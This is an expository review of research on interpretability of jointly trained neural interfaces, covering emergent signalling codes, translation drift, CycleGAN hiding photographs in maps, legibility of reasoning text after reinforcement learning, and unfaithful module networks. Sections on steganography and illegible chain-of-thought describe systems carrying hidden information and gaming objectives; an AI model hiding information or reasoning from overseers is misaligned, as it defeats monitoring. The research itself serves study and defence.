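Tiwari and colleagues also summarize two evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on ordinary probes. Using their benchmark SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual label-free measures did not reliably lead to better results on practical interpretability tasks. An engineer who has speed measurements would therefore do well to start with a linear probe, and to try a sparse autoencoder if she suspects that the interface carries information that nobody has labelled.

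## Speaker and listener networks that invent their own code

In a signalling game, two networks can succeed only if they develop a common code during training. The sender (or speaker) sees something that the receiver (or listener) can't, such as a coloured shape, and sends one or more symbols from a fixed alphabet. The receiver has to use the symbols to identify the shape, in some versions from a set of candidates. Both networks get the same reward if the receiver is right. Nobody assigns meanings to the symbols. The philosopher David Lewis described games of this kind in 1969, and since about 2016 researchers have used them to study the codes that joint training produces. The messages are short enough to write down in full, so anyone can check whether a person could understand them.

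### Training through discrete symbols

Backpropagation relies on small changes, so it can't pass through a discrete symbol, which the sender either picks or doesn't. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) names two common ways around this.

One is to train the sender by reward alone, with a method called REINFORCE. The sender assigns a probability to each possible message for its input x and draws a message m at random. After the receiver has acted, each of the sender's weights moves in proportion to

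(R − b) × (the derivative of log p(m | x) with respect to that weight),

where R is the reward and b is the average reward so far. Suppose the sender sees a circle and draws "a", the receiver picks the circle, and the reward is 1 when the average is 0.5. The first factor is +0.5, so "a" becomes more likely the next time the sender sees a circle. If the receiver had picked the square, for a reward of 0, the factor would have been −0.5 and "a" would have become less likely. The reward applies to the message as a whole and doesn't indicate which symbol in it was at fault.

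The other way is to let the sender send a weighted mixture of symbols during training. In the Gumbel-softmax method, the sender adds random noise to its score for each symbol and turns the results into a mixture that is mostly one symbol, such as 0.9 of "a" and 0.1 of "b". Because the mixture can vary continuously, training can backpropagate the receiver's error through it to work out how to adjust each of the sender's weights. A common variant sends a single symbol to the receiver and uses the mixture only to calculate the gradient, which is therefore approximate.

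### Codes without reusable parts

A compositional code builds messages from parts that keep their meaning. For example, a person who knows the words "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" can understand "blue square" without having heard it before. Several early papers reported that such codes had emerged without supervision. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues tested how much their emergence depended on the rules of the game.

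In their game, one network sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The other has to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape, in two rounds of sending a question symbol and receiving an answer symbol. The researchers trained both networks by reward on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest. In every version of the game, the networks scored near-perfectly on the training objects.

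When each network had 64 symbols, the answering network mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together to identify the object. A filled red triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. On new objects, the questioning network got both properties right only 25.6 percent of the time. Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols, enough for one per property, and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per value. The networks still didn't assign the symbols that way, and the second answer had no meaning apart from the first.

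Stable meanings appeared only when the researchers cut the answer symbols to four and erased the answering network's memory between rounds. Y then meant a question about shape and X a question about colour, and the answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4 percent. Someone with a table of 15 entries, three for the questions and twelve for the answers, could follow every exchange. Kottur and colleagues conclude that compositional codes are among the best solutions to the game, but that training tends to find other solutions with equal reward unless the restrictions rule them out.

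The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) use in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. For every pair of inputs, they count the properties that differ, and then the symbol changes needed to turn one message into the other. The rank correlation between the two lists is the score. Here are two possible codes for four objects:

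| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ax | ax |
| Red square | ay | by |
| Blue circle | bx | ay |
| Blue square | by | bx |

In code 1, the messages for any two objects differ in as many symbols as the objects differ in properties, so the score is 1. In code 2, the messages for the red circle and the red square differ in both symbols, while those for the red circle and the blue square differ in only one, and the score is −0.5. The first symbol of code 2 still gives the shape, but the second doesn't identify the shape or color by itself, since x is used for both red circles and blue squares. A receiver that has learned either code identifies every object.

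A high score means that a code's dictionary could be short, but a person would still need the dictionary to read the code. For example, exchanging a and b throughout code 1 would swap the colours they stand for and leave the score at 1.

In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) claims to have produced a code that humans can understand. The code covers six shapes in red or blue. Messages for red shapes use three symbols, and each has a counterpart used for blue shapes, so a red T is "ee" or "eee" and a blue T is "aa" or "aaa". The message for a red cross, "be", combines "b" for a red vertical line with "e" for a red diagonal cross. Bhardwaj sees some meaning in this, though with so few words it could be a coincidence. A person could learn the whole list in minutes. But in a guessing game with a much larger alphabet and longer messages, the networks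 found consistent messages for only a small part of the inputs.

### Symbols that don't name objects

A pair of networks can succeed at communicating about photographs using a code that has nothing to do with the objects shown. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated a game in which both networks receive the same two pictures of different kinds of thing, and the sender picks one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. Each network takes vectors from an existing vision network, whose weights stay fixed, and converts them into its own vectors.

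To compare these vectors, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar every pair of test pictures was inside each network, then correlated these similarities between networks. The correlation was 0.98 between the sender and receiver, but only 0.33 between either of them and the vision network. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network and −0.27 in the sender. For a picture of a telephone and one of a cabin in a field, the similarity was 0.02 in the vision network and 0.94 in the sender.

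Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise, and the networks still succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To encourage communication about objects, the game's inventors had designed another version in which the sender and receiver see different pictures of the same two kinds of thing. Networks trained on that version scored 87 percent on noise. Switching the target to the other noise image changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99 percent of pairs. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between the two images (perhaps "the one that is brighter at the top") instead of naming what is in either.

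*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that this isn't surprising, because networks can succeed by reducing low-level image content to a short fingerprint. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) cautions that experiments with a fixed vision network relate the code only to that network's output and can't show how vision would change. In a jointly trained car, the perception network would change too.

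The messages can also differ in form from human language, which uses short words for common things. Chaabouni and colleagues trained networks to communicate 1,000 inputs, some far more frequent than others, in messages of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The average message, weighted by frequency, was 29.40 symbols long, compared with 3.68 characters for the thousand most common English words. The most frequent inputs had the longest messages, and many messages used the same symbol repeatedly.

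The preference for long messages seems to come from the receiver. Untrained senders did not favor long messages, but untrained receivers produced more distinct internal vectors for trained senders' long messages than for shorter codes. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty on length, the average message length fell to 7.22 and frequent inputs got shorter messages, though fewer runs succeeded.

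### Messages that have no effect

In a pure guessing game, success shows that the receiver uses the messages, since it has little else to go on. Success doesn't show this when the networks can also act on their own observations. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour. They trained pairs of networks on simple games in which each player's payoff depends on both players' actions. In some cases, a network's messages gave information about its next action but had no effect on the other network. The information was decodable but unused, as was the tense that probes recovered from sentence vectors.

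Most of the measures that Lowe and colleagues surveyed detected only signalling. One measure meant to detect listening compares the sender's messages with the receiver's actions across many games. Suppose the sender always announces its next action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best response, but the payoffs change at random from game to game. The message "1" will then precede each of the receiver's two actions about half the time, so the measure is zero even though the receiver relies on every message. Lowe and colleagues propose a different measure, the causal influence of communication. They intervene on the message between the networks, substituting each possible message in turn while keeping the game fixed, and record how the receiver's action probabilities change.

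The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) follows Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive listening, but *Emergent Language* (2024) also includes cases where a receiver processes a message and then disregards it.

### Coordination without shared meanings

Even messages that the receiver depends on may mean different things to the sender and the receiver. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied agents that take turns in the two roles. Their agents are tables of scores, not neural networks, so the signals' meanings are easy to inspect. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Both then learn only whether the switch position was right for that light.

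Suppose red requires "open" and green requires "close". Agent 1 sends "ba" for red, and agent 2 has learned to open the switch in response. But agent 2 sends "ba" for green, and agent 1 has learned to close the switch in response. The agents make no errors in either direction, yet agent 1 uses "ba" to mean "open" when sending and interprets it as "close" when receiving.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. Pairs of agents always reached the maximum reward of 1.00, but on average the receiver responded to a signal as the sender would have only 49 percent of the time. About 40 percent of the pairs shared meanings throughout, and about as many had reversed them. When a third agent joined, it heard the same signal used in two ways, and the average reward settled at 0.80. If three agents all interacted from the start, they almost always came to share meanings, and a fourth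 could join without lasting trouble. Three agents didn't reliably come to share meanings if two of them never interacted.

In a two-way interface, a dictionary built from the messages a module sends may be wrong for the messages it receives, even when the modules perform perfectly.

### Translating messages and extracting rules

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to produce the dictionary automatically for networks that exchange vectors. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. Nobody speaks both English and the networks' code, so there are no parallel texts to learn a translation from. Instead, they recorded people playing the same game in English. They treated a vector and a phrase as translations of each other if both would lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation.

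Suppose that when the sender produces a certain vector, its car is in the intersection 90 percent of the time and still approaching 10 percent of the time. Among human players, the phrase "crossing now" goes with an 80 percent chance of being in the intersection, and "waiting" with 20 percent. The distance between two beliefs p and q is

D = Σ p · log(p / q),

summed over the possible situations. It is zero when the beliefs are identical. Here it is about 0.037 for "crossing now" and 1.15 for "waiting", so "crossing now" is the better translation. The full method averages D over the contexts in which the two messages might occur.

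The translation that best matches a message's beliefs may not be the one that leads to the right action. For example, a language might have only two words for shapes, "few" and "many" (sides), and a listener might have to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. If the only shape with few sides is large and one of the shapes with many sides is small, calling a large hexagon "few" makes the listener pull the right lever, even though it has many sides. Andreas and colleagues prefer "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about the system. They prove that in an idealized game with a single message, a rational listener and rewards between 0 and 1, translating this way lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D), which is about 0.27 for "crossing now".

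The method worked better than a more conventional translation criterion on the driving game and two guessing games. But it needs records of people playing the same game, and it returns the nearest phrase in those records even if D is large. The beliefs are also those of an ideal listener, so a good translation describes what a message reveals about the sender, but not how much of that the actual receiver uses.

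Vanderplaetse and colleagues extract rules from discrete messages instead. Their algorithm groups messages by a known property of the image, such as the shape it contains, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in all messages. They applied the algorithm to populations of ten senders and ten receivers. In one experiment with drawings of two shapes, seven of the ten positions in a message were constant. The remaining three could indicate that both shapes were filled without showing which was which, and the algorithm found nothing in them about how the shapes were arranged.

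On photographs, the receivers picked the right image about 95 percent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. One sender used a string of 4s and 18s for skateboarding, and no part of the string meant anything alone. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with such codes. On the drawings, where the messages had more structure, accuracy was only 24 to 36 percent. High accuracy therefore didn't mean that the code was easy to interpret. The two sets of images differ in many ways, so these results don't prove that structure hurts performance.

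### A code for rules

Capone (2026) trained small networks to communicate rules in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, a single-author preprint from September 2026. The sender has 2.34 million weights and the receiver has 1.41 million. The sender is given two to four worked examples of a rule for transforming small coloured grids, such as "rotate, then recolour", and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The receiver gets the symbols and a new grid, and has to produce the transformed grid. Each rule has one to three steps, drawn from thirty basic operations.

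The main test uses 100 three-step rules that never appear in training, even rotated, mirrored or recoloured. The receiver got the whole output grid right in 19.1 percent of attempts when the sender had learned from gradients passed through the symbols, and in 15.8 percent when it had learned from reward alone. Replacing the symbols with real-valued vectors gave 19.2 percent, so restricting the interface to eight symbols barely reduced accuracy under gradient training.

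These results depend on training the sender's perception module separately and freezing it. The module holds 2.22 million of the sender's 2.34 million weights, so joint training shaped only a small part of the sender. When Capone trained everything end to end through the symbols, the scores fell to 7.7 percent with gradients and 1.7 percent with reward, in two runs each.

A swap test shows that the receiver relies on the messages. On unfamiliar two-step rules, it filled in 87 percent of grid cells correctly when given the gradient-trained sender's message for that rule, but only 35 percent when given the sender's message for a different rule. Under reward training, the figures were 81 and 36 percent.

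Capone then trained the networks on up to 319 families of rules from the ARC-1 puzzle collection and used two decoders to try to identify the family from the message. One looks for an identical message among examples it has already seen. The other, a nearest-neighbour decoder, picks the message that differs in the fewest positions.

| With 239 rule families | Gradient code | Reward code |
|---|---|---|
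| Family identified from an identical message | 22% | 9% |
| Family identified from the nearest message | 42% | 9% |
| Uses of a family's most common message | 25% | 76% |

Guessing among the 239 families would succeed 0.4 percent of the time. The reward code has only about 50 messages for them. Each family gets the same message fairly consistently, so a person could compile a short dictionary, but each entry would cover nearly five families on average. In the gradient code, messages rarely repeat exactly, but those for the same family are similar. This code carries more information but has no fixed words to put in a dictionary. A researcher who looked only for recurring messages would miss about half of what the nearest-neighbour decoder recovers.

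Neither code builds messages from parts in an obvious way. The message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of its steps only 4 percent of the time in the code learned through reward and 2 percent in the code learned through gradients, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Capone concludes that both codes combine operations in some other way, which the paper doesn't identify.

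### Collapse to one message

Reward training sometimes produced no code at all. When Capone mixed rules of one, two and three steps from the start, the reward-trained sender learned to send nearly the same message for every rule, and accuracy on new three-step rules was 2.3 percent. Once the message is constant, the receiver learns to ignore it, so the sender gets no reward for varying it. Gradient training avoided this problem, as did starting reward training with single operations, the procedure that produced the 15.8 percent result.

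Another remedy is to reward the sender for making its messages depend on its input. Capone adds a term proportional to

H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a symbol is, and each distribution gives the sender's symbol probabilities for one input. Suppose there are two rules. If the sender uses "a" for both, both entropies are zero and so is the difference. If it chooses "a" or "b" at random whatever the rule, both entropies are one bit, and the difference is again zero. If it always uses "a" for one rule and "b" for the other, the difference is one bit. With this term, accuracy rose from 2.3 to 15.0 percent without any change in the order of training.

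Some changes to training increased the number of distinct messages but gave many rules the same usual message, and accuracy stayed low. Across 50 reward-trained runs, accuracy closely followed how often a decoder could identify the rule from the message (a rank correlation of 0.92). Engineers can run the same decoder test before trying to interpret a discrete interface.

Capone couldn't predict which sets of rules would lead to collapse. A second set, with 17 different operations, never led to it. In a small pilot with two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the messages collapsed in all eight runs without the extra term. With the term, seven of the eight checkpoints Capone evaluated had informative codes.

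### Can people learn what a new network can learn?

Capone also froze the sender and trained a new receiver on its messages. This receiver solved 15 percent of the new three-step rules with the gradient code and 11 to 12 percent with the reward code, but only 0.4 percent when Capone shuffled the messages among the examples. The code therefore doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one receiver, and Capone calls it "public".

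A code that a new network can learn is not necessarily one that people can understand. The new receiver had the same design as the old one and trained on 256,000 examples (8,000 steps of 32), more than anyone learning a code by hand would see. What is easy for a network can also be hard for a person, and vice versa. In experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, untrained receivers separated the networks' long, repetitive messages more easily than English words. A new network could presumably also learn the image comparisons that Bouchacourt and Baroni found, but those comparisons worked on noise in which a person sees nothing to describe.

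Capone compared the codes' categories with people's English descriptions of the same ARC-1 rules, and the reward code's categories bore little relation to them. He considers this consistent with the purpose of his work, which was inspired by people with severe aphasia who can convey a rule by gesture or drawing. People could still be able to learn a code that differs from English. Testing this would mean teaching volunteers some messages along with the rules they stand for, then measuring how well the volunteers interpret new messages. Neither Capone nor Chaabouni and colleagues ran such a test, and Kondylidis and colleagues leave experiments with people to future work.

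## A translation chain that drifts from English and a map that hides a photograph

Networks that invent a code from scratch rarely arrive at one that people can read, so engineers might prefer to start with a format people already understand, such as English sentences or street maps. Joint training can still make the messages harder to interpret. They may visibly move away from their original form and meaning, which researchers call drift, or they may look normal while carrying information that people can't see.

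### Two translators with English between them

In an early example of drift, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained negotiating agents on human language and then tuned them on an external reward, and the agents' messages quickly diverged from that language. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) recount this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They studied drift in translation because it is hard to say what a message in a negotiation should have been, while each message in translation has a correct version to compare it with.

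Their sender translates a French sentence into English, and their receiver translates that English into German. Each network first learned its half of the job separately, from transcribed talks. Lee and colleagues then tuned both on a collection of about 30,000 photo captions. The receiver trained in the ordinary way, by raising the probability it gave to the correct German caption. The sender trained with REINFORCE, the reward method used in signalling games, on the reward

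R = log p(correct German caption | English message),

where p is the receiver's probability. If the correct German has a probability of 0.01 after one message and 0.0001 after another, the rewards are −4.6 and −9.2, so training makes the first message more likely. Nothing in this reward refers to English.

The data set also contains English captions, which Lee and colleagues kept for scoring. They used BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation. The German score measures how well the pair does its job, and a fall in the English score indicates drift.

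| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, on German quality alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a fluency reward | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with fluency and image rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Tuning both networks on German quality alone raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. But tuning with the sender frozen, so that its English could not change, still raised the German score by about 6 points. Letting the English drift added only about 2 points, and the German score had a standard deviation of 1.5 across the three runs.

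The drifted messages are visibly damaged. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several more times. The message omits the word "man", yet the receiver still produced the German "Mann". In another case, a sender used "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 test captions that contain the word "child", although the training data never connect the two. The receiver correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German word for "child". A shared reward always allows this relabelling, which is more misleading than an invented symbol would be because "punk" already means something else to an English speaker.

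### Why fluent English isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to reward the sender for writing good English. Lee and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary English text and added each message's log-probability under that model to the sender's reward. For the version in the table, they trained the language model on MS COCO, a large set of image captions.

That extra term depends only on the message, not on the French sentence. Lee and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical sender that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and writes "democracy is a political system". The sentence is fluent, and a receiver could learn what it stands for.

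Their trained networks didn't go that far, but their messages did lose content as they became more fluent. The message about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which reads much better but leaves out the colour of the jacket, as does the German translation. On a test set of talks, senders tuned on German alone produced 32 percent of the adjectives in the reference translations, while senders tuned with the fluency reward as well produced 21 percent.

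The image reward comes from a separate network, already trained on English captions, that scores how well the sender's message matches the photograph the caption describes. Because that network learned the usual meanings of words, a message about a punk on a rock should match a picture of a child less well than a message about a child would. With both rewards, the share of adjectives recovered rose to 33 percent, and Lee and colleagues no longer saw words swapped the way "punk" was. Both rewards were necessary, since the image reward alone barely restored the English.

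Keeping the messages readable did not reduce performance here. The pair with both rewards scored over 3 points higher in German than the pair that was free to drift, plausibly because reward training is a noisy way to learn to choose among 20,000 words, and the extra rewards kept the sender near messages that the receiver could already translate. The remedy does need ordinary English text and captioned photographs as an outside standard. The quality of that standard also matters. With a language model trained on Wikipedia instead of captions, the English score reached only 21.63, or 23.65 with the image reward.

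### A photograph in the grey areas of a map

Readers can see that something is wrong with the drifted English, but *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an interface that has no visible sign of a problem. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and training penalizes F and G when their images look generated to the discriminators.

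A realistic map could still show the wrong place, so CycleGAN adds a cycle-consistency loss:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

The first term measures how much a photograph changes when F turns it into a map and G turns it back. The second does the same for a map turned into a photograph and back. The hope was that G would recover the photograph's content from the roads and buildings drawn on the map.

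An ordinary map can't carry all the detail in a photograph, because it omits roof colours and individual trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Suppose two photographs differ only in the brightness of one roof, which is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. If F draws the same grey patch for both, G has to return the same brightness for both, and its two errors add up to at least 0.6. But if F makes one patch lighter by 1/256, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, G can learn to convert that difference into the right roof. Both errors can then fall to zero while F's output still looks like a map.

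Something like this happened in training. One photograph showed a white roof patterned with black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G's reconstruction had every dot in place. Chu and colleagues first looked for the missing information by amplifying the contrast within each small patch of the map, which revealed a fine pattern in areas that had seemed blank.

To test whether G uses this pattern, they also altered the maps. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3/256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. G therefore gets most of its information about the photograph from the fine pattern, and much less from the streets and buildings a person sees.

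Chu and colleagues also tested how the hidden code is organised. They pasted a tree into a grass field in one copy of a photograph and in a different spot in a second copy, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees, so the code has parts that can be combined. But when they added one of these changes to the map of an entirely different photograph, G did not necessarily draw a tree, and sometimes produced odd marks. A dictionary of pixel patterns would therefore be unreliable even for someone who could see the patterns.

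Both networks adapted to the hidden channel, and G became more sensitive to faint changes in its input. Chu and colleagues could start from almost any map and calculate a faint change that made G produce a photograph of their choice, and the change they needed shrank as training went on.

"Hide" and "cheat" describe the effect and don't imply intention. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results, as an example of a system that satisfies its objective as written but not as its designers meant it. The discriminator and the fluency reward in translation share a weakness. Both check whether a message looks typical of its kind, but not what the receiver gets from it. Interfaces made of named concepts can carry extra information for similar reasons.

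### Filtering the map

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an additional channel to carry the extra information openly, but did not test this. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) instead tried to remove the hidden signal from CycleGANs that turn masks, drawings of where cell nuclei should be, into realistic microscope images and back. The images and masks then train a segmentation network to outline nuclei, and the hidden signal ruins this training data. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the network that turns images back into masks still recovered the whole original mask almost perfectly.

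Their remedy is a low-pass filter, which breaks the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and removes the finest half before the image reaches the second network. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image. They trained a segmentation network on the generated images, paired with the masks that CycleGAN recovered from them, and tested it on real microscope images. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a real nucleus.

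| | Without filter (%) | With filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (detections that were correct) | 74.3 | 94.0 |
| Recall (real nuclei found) | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| F1 (a combination of the two) | 68.6 | 74.0 |

With a stricter overlap requirement, F1 rose from 43.3 to 67.4 percent. On a more uniform set of cells, which had less hidden signal to begin with, the gain under the looser requirement was only 2 points. Utz and colleagues also tested two earlier remedies. A denoising network did about as well as the filter under the looser requirement (74.7 percent) but worse under the stricter one (62.4 percent). Adding random noise to the images seemed to remove the signal but made training so unstable that F1 averaged 50.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 37.

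Even with the filter, some nuclei in the original masks were missing from the images, but the recovered masks now omitted them too, so they matched what the images showed. The method relies on the hidden signal being finer than any detail the second network needs for its task. That holds for the outlines of nuclei, but a filter wouldn't remove information stored in coarser patterns.

### Reasoning text after reinforcement learning

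Drift has become a practical concern with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The same model writes and reads the text, so there are no separate sender and receiver modules. The incentive is similar, though, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones, and a common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores only the final answer. The measurements below concern legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text. Legible text may still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

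By one measure, AI models' written reasoning was very legible in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate reasoning texts from 0 (gibberish, or in a different language from the question) to 4 (easy for the user to follow throughout). On hard problems, five reasoning models averaged between 97.3 and 99.9 percent of the maximum, and no text scored below 2. The ratings cover only correct answers, and an AI rater may be able to follow text that a person can't. The researchers also didn't compare these models with the same models before reinforcement learning.

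Individual excerpts can look much worse. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which "Ear illusions" is a complete sentence between notes about code. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the newer GPT-6 Astra plans in its own algebraic shorthand while solving puzzle games. These examples show that illegible reasoning occurs in leading models, but not how often.

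In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much reasoning texts help a weaker model. They collected 84,396 texts from 12 models, gave two small models increasingly long portions of each, and recorded how often those models then answered correctly. More accurate models tended to write less helpful texts, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. The test also penalises clear writing that skips steps, and the models differ in far more than their reinforcement learning.

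Sullivan and Koller isolated the effect of training more directly. They took three small models that had learned only to continue text and trained two versions of each on school mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning on the final answer and the other by imitation of worked solutions. They repeated the training five times for each version. Three other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. The summary score, which is negative when reinforcement learning produced less legible text than imitation did, was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. The pattern was the same when they compared versions with similar accuracy.

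They attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen produced a correct answer to about 61 percent of the problems but often kept writing afterwards, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8 and 3 percent and had to learn new behaviour. In one Llama solution, the cost of grooming a dog became the cost of the dog, a shift in meaning much like that of "punk". Llama models trained from different random starting points were worse at following one another's solutions after reinforcement learning than after imitation, and so were the Gemma models. This suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. With only three models, however, the effect of novelty is hard to separate from that of other differences between them, and none of the readers were human.

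### Does legible reasoning cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller also offer proofs that a reward for correct answers allows drift to grow without limit, while imitating a fixed set of solutions limits it. They define drift as the divergence D that Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs, here measured between the reasoning and answers that people would write and those the model writes. The reward doesn't limit drift because it stays the same if the text changes but the answers don't.

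Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach, and infer that legibility may have to suffer as models improve. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because D covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a problem right 90 percent of the time. As a model's chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero, D grows without limit, even if the model's reasoning text stays the same. They acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if text that used to accompany wrong answers now leads to right ones, its meaning must have changed. They haven't yet tested this claim in an experiment.

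The theorem also concerns the best possible model, whereas Lee and colleagues' translators did better with constraints because of what training actually found. Results for reasoning models are mixed. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this improved readability but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped reasoning in the required language altogether when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for language consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy.

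Training on supervised examples first seems to help keep reasoning readable. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning alone became incoherent and then stopped writing any reasoning, while still earning its rewards. Models that had first imitated written reasoning stayed coherent under the same method, although a different reinforcement method tended to shorten what they wrote. In *R^3* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, reinforcement learning after a preparatory stage made the plans more deliberate and left their format intact, based on a reading of the output for 30 scenes.

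During reinforcement learning, Jiao and colleagues make the model write jointly with a frozen copy of itself from before that training. At each new word, a coin toss decides which of the two writes next, and the model being trained gets a reward only if the joint solution is correct. Training therefore favors text that the frozen copy can continue.

| Training | Problems solved alone (%) | Partner's surprise per token |
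|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 0.129 |
| The same, stopped early | 53.1 | 0.114 |
| With a strong penalty for drifting | 50.2 | 0.114 |
| With the partner | 54.9 | 0.118 |

A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. Surprise is the average negative log-probability that the partner assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), so lower numbers mean more predictable text. Training with the partner changed accuracy by no more than the margin of error and made the text somewhat more predictable, while the strong penalty lowered accuracy by over 5 points. When the two models took turns writing whole reasoning steps, the model trained with a partner kept 99.8 percent of its solo score, compared with 94.3 percent for the model trained the ordinary way.

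Jiao and colleagues caution that a partner can help finish a solution without understanding it. They want to train with partners that match particular levels of human skill, but say suitable stand-ins for people don't yet exist.

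## Reasoning modules that do not do the job they are named for

Engineers can give each module in a network a name and a task, such as finding objects or counting them. A person could then read the modules' intermediate outputs as steps in a solution. But joint training can move work from one module to another without changing the format of any output, so that the names no longer describe what the modules do.

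### Find, filter and count

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs a neural network for most of its steps. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The example comes from *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether such modules do what their names suggest. In the paper's networks for images, a detector first proposes 36 boxes per picture. "Find" gives each box a probability of containing a dog, "filter" lowers the probability of any box whose dog isn't black, and "count" turns the probabilities into a number. If one box contains a black dog, another a brown dog and a third a ball, "find" should pass on (1, 1, 0) and "filter" (1, 0, 0). The counts, 2 and 1, differ, so the sentence is false.

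People choose the output format in advance, with one probability per box, but the usual loss scores only the final "true" or "false", so training decides what the probabilities mean. To check the sentence "Exactly one dog is black", the network needs only count(filter[black](find[dogs])). If the image shows a black dog and a brown dog, find could return (1, 0, 0), marking only the black dog, and filter could change nothing. The count and the loss would be the same as if find had marked both dogs and filter had removed the brown one. But someone reading find's output would wrongly conclude that the network had overlooked the brown dog.

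### How one module takes over another's work

One cause is that LXMERT, the pretrained model that supplies the modules' word vectors, computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. The vector for "car" in "red car" can therefore also contain information about redness. The find module can then select only the red cars, which makes the filter module redundant. In one photograph, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas, presumably because the vector also reflected the word "eating" and no llama was eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words before computing the vector, the find module selected the llamas.

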